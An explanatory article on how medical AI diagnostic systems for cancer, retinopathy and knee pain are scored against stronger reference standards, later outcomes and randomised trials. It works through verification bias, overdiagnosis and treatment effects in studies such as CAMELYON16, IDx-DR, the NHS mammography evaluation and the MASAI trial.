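When breast cancer spreads, it usually reaches nearby lymph nodes first. Surgeons remove the node it is most likely to reach, and a pathologist searches thin slices of it for metastases, which are deposits of spreading cancer. The ordinary stain, haematoxylin and eosin, colours every cell, so a small cluster of cancer cells is easy to overlook. Immunohistochemistry instead uses coloured antibodies that stick to one protein, in this case cytokeratin, which breast cancer cells contain and the surrounding immune cells do not.

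CAMELYON16, a competition held in 2015 and 2016, used an antibody stain to help set its reference. The organisers collected 399 slides from two Dutch hospitals. Two students outlined the metastases, and one of two expert pathologists checked each slide. For the difficult slides and all those that looked free of cancer, they also examined tissue stained with the antibody. The algorithms received only the ordinary slides. Twenty-three teams submitted 32 algorithms, which the organisers tested on 129 slides, 49 with metastases.

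| Reader | AUC | Time for 129 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.994 | Not recorded |
| Five best algorithms, average | 0.960 | Not recorded |
| One pathologist, no time limit | 0.966 | About 30 hours |
| Best of 11 pathologists, two-hour target | 0.884 | About 2 hours |
| Average of the 11 pathologists | 0.810 | About 2 hours |

The 11 pathologists had less than a minute per slide. They caught 93% of the slides with a metastasis of 2 mm or more, but only 38% of those in which every metastasis was smaller. They rarely raised false alarms (their specificity was 98.5%).

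The competition was a harder test for the pathologists than their normal work. Small metastases made up more than half of the positive slides, far more than in practice. Pathologists also normally see slices from several depths of a node, and Dutch rules require the antibody stain whenever they see no metastasis on the ordinary slide, so in routine work they would have found some of the metastases the panel missed. The results are good evidence that an algorithm can find small metastases on ordinary slides that hurried pathologists overlook, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform a pathology department.

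The benefit of the stain is clearest in the results of the pathologist who had no time limit. This pathologist spent an average of 14 minutes per slide and marked no healthy tissue as cancer, but missed 27.6% of the individual metastases. If similar pathologists had built the reference from the ordinary slides alone, they would have left out many of these metastases.

Pathologists can miss metastases even with the antibody stain, as Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. The paper describes the full collection, which grew to 1,399 slides from five hospitals for a second competition. To look for errors, the team examined slides on which the best algorithms disagreed with the reference, and corrected three labels. That is a very low rate, but the check could not reveal a metastasis that the algorithms had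 missed too. For the whole collection, they describe using the stain when the ordinary slide left the label unclear, so a metastasis that nobody suspected would not by itself have led them to use it. The first labels came from the hospitals' original reports, which offer some protection because of the Dutch rule on apparently clean nodes.

The organisers left out slides that contained only isolated tumour cells, in clusters of up to 0.2 mm, because doctors dispute whether these matter to the patient. CAMELYON16 scores therefore don't measure how well an algorithm finds the smallest deposits. The second competition included these slides.

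Researchers have since built similar detectors for other cancers. *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* (2026) still describes the pathologist's reading as the conventional gold standard, but notes that it is prone to false negatives.

Developers can also use laboratory test results to train models to predict things that pathologists do not normally read from a slide. One example is microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. The developer labels each tumour's ordinary slide with the test result, so the labels do not depend on a pathologist's opinion of the slide, then trains a model to predict the result and scores it on other patients who had the same test. A high score means that the tissue's appearance carries some information about the defect, but the model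 may only have learned to recognise a type of tumour in which the defect is common. To rule this out, the developer has to check that the model still works among tumours of the same type. The patients also need to be representative, because a hospital that tests only suspicious tumours produces labels only for those.

### Better images of the same eye

IDx-DR is a program that decides, without a doctor, whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye for the software.

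Professional photographers then took much better images of each eye, four stereo pairs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses near-infrared light to produce a three-dimensional image and can measure swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's output, and the reference was still a majority vote among experts.

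Among the 819 patients with complete results, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration then authorised it, making it the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician's interpretation. Its maker paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results. If the software had been wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a complete reference grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

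An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software received. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop: the wider stereo photographs, the skill of the professional photographers, and a less selected group of patients. The trial cannot separate their effects, but the first points to a weakness of any reference made from the model's own images. Neither the graders nor the software can see disease outside the frame, so it is not counted as missed.

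The results for macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina, are harder to interpret because the software gives a single answer for retinopathy and oedema together. OCT scans showed that 19 patients had oedema. From the photographs, the readers recognised it in only six of them, while the software flagged 16, including ten of the 13 the readers had missed. But the software may have flagged some of these patients because of bleeding or other damage that the readers had also seen, so the figures do not establish that it detected swelling better than they did.

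The two methods also use different definitions of oedema. The readers looked for thickening or fatty deposits close to the centre of the retina on photographs, while the OCT definition required the central millimetre to be more than 300 micrometres thick. The readers identified oedema in 29 patients, 23 of whom did not have it according to OCT. OCT measures thickness more precisely, but it also identifies a partly different group of patients. The software flagged 28 of the 29 patients who had oedema by the photographic definition (97%) and 16 of the 19 who had it by the OCT definition (84%).

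Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading standard. The trial did not have doctors examine its own patients, so the comparison is only rough.

Developers of later systems have kept this design. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, compared another autonomous program with a reading centre's experts in three trials with over 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of IDx-DR's successor, which needs only one picture per eye from a cheaper handheld camera. These pictures cover much less of the retina than the reference photographs do, so the comparison tests the camera as well as the software. This is appropriate because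 missing the disease is just as bad for the patient whether the camera or the program is at fault.

### The full medical record

Doctors often learn the right diagnosis only after further visits, tests and treatment. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) used this hindsight to judge decisions made at the first visit. The model, developed by DeepMind with Moorfields Eye Hospital, reads an OCT scan and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. For 997 patients who were not in the training data, graders used the medical records, including what happened later, to determine the final diagnosis and the referral that would have been best.

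Eight other experts from the hospital, four retina specialists and four optometrists, made the same decision for each patient. They first saw only the scan, as the model did. In a later session, they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes.

| Reader | Wrong referrals, scan only | With photograph and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.5% | Not tested |
| Two best specialists | 6.7% and 6.8% | Close to the model |
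| Other six experts | Significantly more than the model | Three close to the model, three significantly worse |

The scan-only comparison measures skill at reading scans, and the model did at least as well as any of the experts. But in a clinic, experts also have the patient's notes, and with them five of the eight came close to the model's error rate. The model never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent care.

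The lead over the best specialists is too small to establish that the model was better. The model made 55 mistakes, and the best specialist made about 67. If just six of the 997 reference labels were wrong in the model's favour, correcting them would erase the lead, because each correction would remove one of the specialist's mistakes and add one to the model's. De Fauw and colleagues accordingly call the performance comparable.

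Some errors of this kind are likely, because the record is not independent of the first scan. The doctor who read that scan chose the treatment, and for some diseases the team's labelling process accepted treatment as confirmation of the diagnosis. A patient treated unnecessarily could therefore count as having the disease. To reduce this risk, junior and senior graders reviewed the full notes of the test patients. The team left out scans it could not attach a diagnosis to, and these may have been harder than average for both the model and the experts.

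Even so, the record settled many cases that a panel would have found difficult. Given all the information, all eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of patients. For secondary diseases, which did not affect the referral, De Fauw and colleagues instead used the experts' majority vote as the reference, which they acknowledge favoured the experts.

A second test used scans from another manufacturer's machine. At first, the model got 46.6% of referrals wrong, because it labelled differences in the images' appearance as extra layers of the retina. The team retrained the part that identifies tissue, using 152 additional scans, and the model then made four mistakes in 116 patients. Five specialists who had the photographs and notes made between two and four mistakes each, so the model had no advantage over them.

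### The patient's own report

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a breakdown of the joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. The grade predicts pain poorly. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect.

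In 2021, American computer scientists and economists tested these explanations with a network called ALG-P. They trained it to predict a patient's reported knee pain from an X-ray of the knee, without using the radiologists' grades as labels. The data came from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and the researchers kept 1,295 of them for testing. The table gives the difference in average pain between groups, on a 100-point scale.

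| Adjustment | Black and other patients | Lower and higher income | Without and with a college degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| ALG-P | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and ALG-P for 43%, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the knee itself. However, a network could produce the same result by recognising a patient's race or the clinic that took the X-ray. ALG-P still predicted pain better than the grade within racial groups, and the researchers saw no sign that it relied on the clinic. A network trained without Black patients explained much less of the gap than networks trained on equally large mixed groups, but still more than the grade did.

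These checks make hidden damage in the knee a plausible explanation, but the researchers could not identify which X-ray features the network used. ALG-P also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

Patients' reports of pain can show that a radiologist's osteoarthritis grade leaves out something visible on the X-ray that is related to their pain. Unlike an antibody stain or a better scan, they cannot show that the grade is wrong, because pain and joint damage don't always occur together. The omission matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a new knee. In a simulation, replacing the grade with ALG-P raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether surgery would relieve these patients' pain.

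### Tests that only some patients receive

Pancreatic cancer is usually fatal because doctors find it late. Radiologists look for it on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye. Hospitals routinely take scans without the dye for other reasons, but radiologists long considered the cancer impossible to identify on them. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* describes PANDA, a network for these scans that is unrelated to the prostate competition of the same name. Its developers trained it on 3,208 patients from one centre. In 6,239 patients from ten centres, it detected pancreatic lesions with an AUC of 0.986 to 0.996. It outperformed the average of 33 readers by 34.1% in sensitivity and 6.3% in specificity at identifying the most common type of pancreatic cancer. Shen, Jamali and Katona (2025) add in *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic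 cancer* that it did better even when the human readers had scans with contrast.

PANORAMA involved more radiologists and found a smaller difference. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (Khan, Belhaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for 68 radiologists from 12 countries.

The strength of these comparisons depends on how researchers know who had cancer. The strongest confirmation comes from a pathologist examining tissue from a biopsy or operation. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*, a meta-analysis from 2026, lists pathological diagnosis as the reference standard for studies of this kind. One of those studies trained its model on 696 people with cancer and 1,080 without. Pathology can confirm the cancers, but doctors do not take tissue from a pancreas that looks healthy. For most people without cancer,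 researchers have to rely on a clean scan report, which is again a radiologist's judgement, or wait to see whether cancer appears.

This matters most when a system moves from selected cases to ordinary patients. PANDA was also tested on 20,530 consecutive patients, with a reported sensitivity of 92.9% and specificity of 99.9% for lesions. Few of these patients would have had a reason to have a biopsy. Unless the researchers had another way to find lesions that both the software and the hospital's doctors missed, verification bias would make the software look more sensitive than it is.

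Researchers cannot give everyone the stronger test, because sampling the pancreas carries risks. Even with very high specificity, a program produces many false alarms when a disease is rare. If one person in 1,000 had the disease, a program with PANDA's sensitivity and specificity would find 93 of the 100 cases among 100,000 people and also flag about 100 people without it. Shen and colleagues warn that such false alarms could lead to unnecessary tissue sampling and surgery. For people the program clears, the only practical check is usually to follow them until a missed cancer would have caused symptoms.

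## Checking against what later happened to the patient

Hospitals keep old scans, and years later they often know what happened to the patients. Researchers can run a new model on those scans and score both its answers and the original doctors' readings against the diagnoses that followed. The model sees only what was available at the time, so neither it nor the doctors had access to the outcome.

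Breast screening suits this design because programmes record each reader's decision and invite the same women back at regular intervals. In the UK, women aged 50 to 70 have a mammogram every three years. Two readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a further human review called arbitration decides, and some services also arbitrate every proposed recall. Some cancers are found in the tests that follow a recall. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear result but before the next scheduled screen, usually because the woman notices symptoms. Next-round cancers are found at the next screen.

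### Why follow-up has to include the next screen

Suppose researchers count only the cancers that doctors found straight away. A woman without symptoms has a biopsy only if the readers recall her, so the count includes only cancers that the readers caught. Their final decisions therefore have 100% sensitivity by construction, which a model can at best match. If the model flags a cancer that the readers missed, the researchers record a false alarm. This is an extreme case of verification bias, because the readers being tested decide who gets a biopsy.

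McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, call this the gatekeeper effect. They measured the original readers' sensitivity over longer and longer follow-up periods. Sensitivity was extremely high at first and dropped steeply once the period included the next screen. Some of the decline came from new tumours nobody could have seen on the first mammogram, but those would accumulate gradually, so the steep drop suggests that the next screen revealed cancers the readers had missed.

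Google's researchers followed British women for 39 months, which is the three-year screening interval plus three months for late appointments. Of 25,856 women, 414 were diagnosed with cancer in that time. Google's program had a specificity 1.2 percentage points higher than the first reader's. Its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher, which could have been chance. It did not outperform the second reader or the final decision. At one American hospital, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, the program's specificity was 5.7 points higher than the radiologists' and its sensitivity was 9.4 points higher.

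Longer follow-up makes the task harder for both human readers and AI. The program's AUC on the British mammograms was 0.966 for cancers diagnosed within 12 months and 0.889 for those diagnosed within 39 months.

### A larger test in the NHS

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of the program on mammograms from 115,973 women. Five NHS screening services had taken most of the mammograms in 2015 and 2016. The study again used 39 months of follow-up. Its team included many Google employees.

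| Measure | First reader | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Women flagged for recall | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 7.54 | 9.33 |

The program was clearly more sensitive than the first reader, and its specificity was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than the five-point margin the team had set in advance. The same held against the second reader and the final decision. A difference within that margin can still mean extra recalls. Over the whole group, the program flagged about 208 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more without it, or roughly five additional false alarms for each additional cancer. The team had chosen thresholds to favour sensitivity.

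Verification bias is clear when the 2,001 cancers are grouped by when doctors found them. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| After the screen under study | 876 | 91.3% (about 800) |
| Before the next screen (interval) | 336 | 25.0% (84) |
| At the next screen (next-round) | 789 | 25.1% (198) |
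| All | 2,001 | 54.1% (about 1,082) |

If Kelly and colleagues had counted only the first row, the program would have scored 91.3% and double reading would automatically have scored 100%. When they included the later cancers, the program scored higher than double reading, with the same answers on the same mammograms.

A program that flags 5.7% of healthy women would flag about 19 of the 336 interval cancers by chance. This one flagged 84, so chance explains only a minority of those flags. In the two services where staff had marked the lesions, it pointed to the right lesion in 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged, so it was not always reacting to the tumour itself.

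The program did particularly well on women attending for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and it flagged slightly more cancers (10.0 per 1,000 women against 9.2, a difference that could be chance). At a first visit, human readers lack an advantage they usually have, an earlier mammogram to compare with. Among women who had attended before, the program flagged the most cancers but would also have recalled the most women.

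### How much was visible at the time

Many of the later cancers may have been impossible to see at screening, which could help explain why a program that outperforms radiologists had a sensitivity of only 54.1%. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists found no sign of cancer in 68.9% of them. The share was 41% in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers after three-dimensional mammograms.

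A model might still detect signs of cancer in mammograms that look normal to human reviewers. The Norwegian study *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 interval cancers whose screening mammograms had received a program's highest risk score. In 37 of them (31%), the program had marked the correct location on a mammogram that the reviewers considered normal even in hindsight.

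Some of the 37 marks may have matched by chance. Each breast appears in two views, and a mark counted as correct if it matched the cancer's location in either one. For the cancers with clearer signs, 12 of 25 correct marks matched in both views. For those with vague signs or none, only 14 of 68 did. The lower rate could be because faint tumours may show up in only one view, or because some matches were due to chance, which is unlikely to produce a match in both.

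### Pancreatic scans reported as normal

For pancreatic cancer, researchers have gone further and tested a model only on scans in which radiologists had originally seen nothing suspicious. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes REDMOD, a program developed at the Mayo Clinic that outlines the pancreas on a CT scan, measures 40 features, mostly of the tissue's texture, and calculates a risk score for the whole organ. It does not locate a tumour, because these scans show none that anyone could outline for training.

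The test set contained scans from 63 people who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer three months to about three years later, and from 430 who were not. The controls had at least three years of follow-up, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. Two abdominal radiologists read the same scans without knowing the outcome.

| Measure | Two radiologists | REDMOD |
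|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 38.9% | 73.0% |
| Sensitivity more than two years before diagnosis | 23.0% | 68.0% |
| Specificity | 92.2% | 81.1% |

REDMOD's detections came a median of 475 days before diagnosis. The figures for more than two years before diagnosis are based on few patients, and even the overall sensitivity has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 60.0% to 78.7%.

Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports the radiologists' specificity, which implies that REDMOD raised more than twice as many false alarms as they did. Its lead in sensitivity may therefore partly reflect a lower threshold. If REDMOD's scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without a later cancer, raising its threshold to match the radiologists' specificity would reduce its sensitivity to about 45% (calculated from its AUC of 0.82) or 53% (from the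 results in the table). Both estimates are still better than the radiologists' 38.9%, but far from double, and with 63 cancers the six-point gap at the lower estimate could easily be chance.

The choice of scans also favours the program. The test excluded any cancer that the first radiologist noticed, so it includes only cancers that a human missed. Short-term screening studies have the opposite bias, because they include only cancers that humans found. The result bears on whether REDMOD could add something after a radiologist has cleared a scan, but it cannot establish whether the program or radiologists would find more pancreatic cancers overall. Hall (2026) notes in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* that the two radiologists in the comparison had only three years of experience after residency.

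Age could account for some of the signal. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, describes the controls as matched for age but gives average ages of 69 for the people who developed cancer and 64 for those who did not. The pancreas changes with age, and a program that measures texture could detect those changes.

In the test set, about one person in eight went on to develop the cancer. REDMOD correctly flagged 46 of them and wrongly flagged about 81 of the controls, so more than a third of its alarms were right. The cancer is far rarer among ordinary patients. If 10 people in a group of 10,000 will develop it, REDMOD would flag about 7 of them, given its sensitivity of 73.0%. Its specificity was 81.3% in a separate group of 539 people from several hospitals. At that rate, it would also flag about 1,870 of the other 9,990 people, so fewer than one alarm in 250 would be right.

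The radiologists would do little better, with about 4 true alarms and 780 false ones. Testing people at higher risk helps more. If 100 of the 10,000 will develop the cancer, REDMOD gives about 73 true alarms and 1,850 false ones, so about one alarm in 26 is true. The researchers' next study, AI-PACED, enrols people at higher risk, such as those who have recently developed diabetes, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*.

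Even when the AI correctly flags pancreatic cancer, doctors have no visible lump to biopsy. Ajit Goenka, the senior researcher, acknowledges in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* that nobody has yet defined how to resolve such cases, whereas breast screening has established follow-up tests. Khan and colleagues found no study showing that AI for pancreatic imaging improved survival.

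### Do a model's cancer grades predict death better?

Doctors grade prostate tumours partly to predict which ones will kill, so researchers can check the grades against later deaths. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) tested a Google model this way. The model had learned Gleason patterns from pathologists' annotations. The study used slides from 2,807 men who had their prostates removed in Graz, Austria, between 1995 and 2014. The model measured the percentage of each tumour that showed each pattern, and the team converted these percentages into a risk score.

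The main measure was the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher score. It resembles the AUC but accounts for time, and guessing gives 0.5. For the 1,517 men with a grade in their original pathology report, the C-index for death from prostate cancer was 0.87 for the model and 0.79 for the pathologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.01 to 0.15. Little of the model's lead came from its continuous score, which can separate patients more finely than five grade groups. The model still reached 0.85 when the team sorted its scores into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists'.

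The pathologists placed 436 men in the three highest grade groups. The model placed 181 of these men in its two lowest groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer during follow-up.

Here a model trained on pathologists' labels predicted deaths better than pathologists' grades did, which measuring its agreement with a panel could not have shown. The evidence is modest. Only 53 of the 1,517 men died of the disease. The pathologists' grades came from routine reports written while the grading rules were changing, and specialists might have done better. The team also used deaths among these same patients to set the weights in the risk score. They left each man out when setting the weights for his own score, but the score was still tuned to the local patients, while the pathologists' grades were not.

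Eminaga, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images*, trained a model on tissue from 600 men, using labels that recorded whether a blood test had shown the cancer returning after surgery. They left pathologists' grades out of the training so that the model would not learn the pathologists' habits, and used its scores to define four risk groups. In two Canadian sets of patients, one of them from the same research network as the training data, these risk groups fitted the pattern of prostate cancer deaths better than the pathologists' grades did. In a third, American set, the older Gleason scores fitted slightly better, although the difference could be chance.

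A model can also add information that the grade leaves out. *Harnessing machine learning to predict prostate cancer survival* describes work by Pinckaers and colleagues, who matched men whose cancer returned with men of the same age, race, stage and pathologist-assigned Gleason score. The network's score could distinguish the two groups even though their Gleason scores were the same. It also predicted recurrence in 204 men from another hospital after adjustment for grade.

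The most recent of these studies, *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026), tested Mulliqi and colleagues' grading model on old biopsies from 965 Swedish men. Men whom the model placed in the highest grade group had roughly five to seven times the risk of dying of prostate cancer compared with men in the lowest. But it detected no cancer in the biopsies of 58 men who had the disease, and 18 of them died of it. The pathologists had graded single tissue samples rather than whole patients, so Ji and colleagues thought it would be unfair to compare them with the model on mortality and did not do so.

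Survival has been harder to predict in bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model directly on survival, but it reached AUCs of only 0.70 and 0.69 for predicting death from the disease within five years. Its score improved predictions based on nine features doctors already had, so the slides contained some information those features did not.

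### Cancers that would never have caused harm

A biopsy can confirm that a woman has breast cancer, but not that the cancer would ever have harmed her. Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused harm. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports estimates of the overdiagnosis rate in breast screening from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. In a study that uses later diagnoses as labels, flagging a harmless cancer counts as a success. A program that was very good at finding such cancers would therefore get an excellent score even though it did patients more harm than good.

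The NHS results are fairly reassuring on this point. Kelly and colleagues classed invasive cancers and the more aggressive non-invasive ones as higher-risk. The program caught 55% of these, and the first reader caught 44%. For lower-risk cancers, the figures were 53% and 47%, so the program's lead was larger for the cancers that matter more to detect. The 84 interval cancers it flagged are also unlikely to include many harmless ones, since most interval cancers cause symptoms. It is less clear how many of the 198 next-round cancers were harmless, because doctors found them by screening. Some invasive cancers also grow too slowly to matter, and nobody can tell which ones by looking under a microscope.

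Researchers can avoid the problem by counting deaths from the disease instead of diagnoses, as in the prostate studies. They then need many more patients or much more time, because deaths are rarer and come later.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

Treatment can make a correct high-risk grade look wrong. Suppose pathologists grade 100 men as high-risk, and 30 of them would die of their cancers without treatment. If treatment saves 20 of the 30, only ten men die, and the pathologists appear to have exaggerated the danger. A model that wrongly graded some of these men as low-risk looks correct when they survive. This bias favours the model in a retrospective study because doctors acted on the pathologists' grades and never saw the model's.

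Wulczyn and colleagues tried to limit the effect of differences in treatment by studying men who had all had the same operation. After a biopsy alone, one man may have surgery while another only has regular check-ups. They also separated the men by whether the Graz hospital had given them further treatment.

| Men in the prostate study | Pathologists' C-index | Model's C-index |
|---|---|---|
| No known further treatment (1,327) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
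| Known further treatment (190) | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The model's advantage was similar in both groups, so further treatment probably does not explain the main result. But the hospital's records covered only treatment given there, and some of the 181 men whom the model moved to a lower-risk group may have survived because doctors treated them as high-risk.

*HistoNav* (Xu, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of bowel cancer patients at the stages studied have chemotherapy after surgery, so their survival depends on the drugs as well as the tumour.

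### Missing patients and old images

Researchers need a later clear mammogram to count a woman as free of cancer, and many women do not have one. McKinney and colleagues excluded 5,990 of 31,766 British test cases (19%) because follow-up was insufficient. Kelly and colleagues replaced most such women with similar women who had returned, and kept only those about to become too old for routine invitations. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who were too poor or disadvantaged to attend regularly. If the program works less well for these women, the study would not have shown it.

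Cancer records can also be incomplete. The local databases lacked some interval cancers, so the NHS team added randomly chosen ones, some from as early as 2011 or as late as 2018, until each service's rate matched the officially reported one. This should make the overall sensitivity more realistic, but it also makes that figure depend partly on the official rates. The 25.0% figure for interval cancers does not depend on those rates, provided that the added cases resemble the missing ones.

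Deaths are usually easier to trace than recurrences. In the Austrian study, the hospital had no follow-up on recurrence for 81% of the 1,517 men, but national death certificates gave the cause of death for those who had died. The certificates introduce errors, however, because a doctor has to decide which disease caused the death.

Long follow-up also means that the images are old by the time a study is published. The NHS study appeared about ten years after most of its mammograms were taken, and screening services have replaced machines since then. Even within the study, the program flagged 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older Hologic machine. When the team later ran the program on current patients, without acting on its results, its original thresholds again flagged too many women.

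The age of a tissue slide can also affect how well a model performs on it. Ji and colleagues found that their model agreed with a pathologist almost as well on biopsies from 1998 to 2001 (a weighted kappa of 0.83) as on those from 2012 to 2015 (0.87). But two general-purpose pathology models did worse the older the slides were. A study with 20 years of follow-up has to use old slides, so it could underrate a model that would work well on fresh tissue.

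Finally, a flag on an old scan doesn't prove that the program would have led to an earlier diagnosis. The NHS researchers credited the program with a detection if it flagged the scan of a woman who was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, but nobody recalled her for tests because of the flag. Tests at the time might have found nothing. She might also not have been recalled, because human arbitrators can overrule the program. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study in which arbitrators overruled it for 93 women with cancer.

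## Randomised trials and records of routine use

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to one of two procedures, such as screening with or without AI, and compare what happens to them. Doctors in the AI group act on the program's output. If the groups are large, both start with about the same number of undetected cancers. If doctors then find more cancers in one group, or fewer surface later, the procedure is the likely cause. Because researchers compare only totals, they don't need to know the correct answer for each scan, but they also can't tell whether the program was right about any particular patient.

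The trial of IDx-DR, the retinal screening program, followed new patients but was not randomised. Because it had no comparison group, it could measure the software's accuracy but not whether patients at clinics that use it are more likely to get treatment or keep their sight.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The women had their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. When the final results came out in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

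In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Because most mammograms had one reader instead of two, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

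Cancers could be missed without the second reader, so the team chose interval cancers as the main outcome and set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) with detection rates that *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) takes from an earlier report on the trial.

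| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be lower |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Higher with AI |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Higher with AI |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference detected |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion because the upper end of that range, 18% more interval cancers, was just within the 20% margin. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

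Some accounts of the trial blur this distinction. Lund University, which ran the trial, reports fewer missed cancers in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, based on 82 interval cancers against 93. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need well over half a million women to distinguish a 12% reduction from none.

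The evidence that AI support increased detection is much stronger. Radiologists working with it found 29% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. The rise in sensitivity largely follows from this. With interval cancers counted as missed, the AI group's sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. (These figures are much higher than the 54.1% in the NHS study partly because that study also counted next-round cancers as missed.)

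Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screens. The other 1.2 might have been found at the next screen, some years later or never. The AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screen if AI brought diagnoses forward, but the groups' later rates will stay closer together if many of the extra cancers were harmless. Sensitivity cannot distinguish these possibilities. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Lund University, which is somewhat reassuring.

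The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive than in the other group (75 against 89), fewer were larger than 2 cm or otherwise more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer were outside the slow-growing luminal A subtype (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively, without formally testing the differences.

MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so its results are limited evidence of how the program would perform alone. The trial also changed the number of readers, the information they had about risk, and the marks on the image at the same time. The extra detections could have come from any of these changes, or from radiologists paying closer attention to the few mammograms with a high score.

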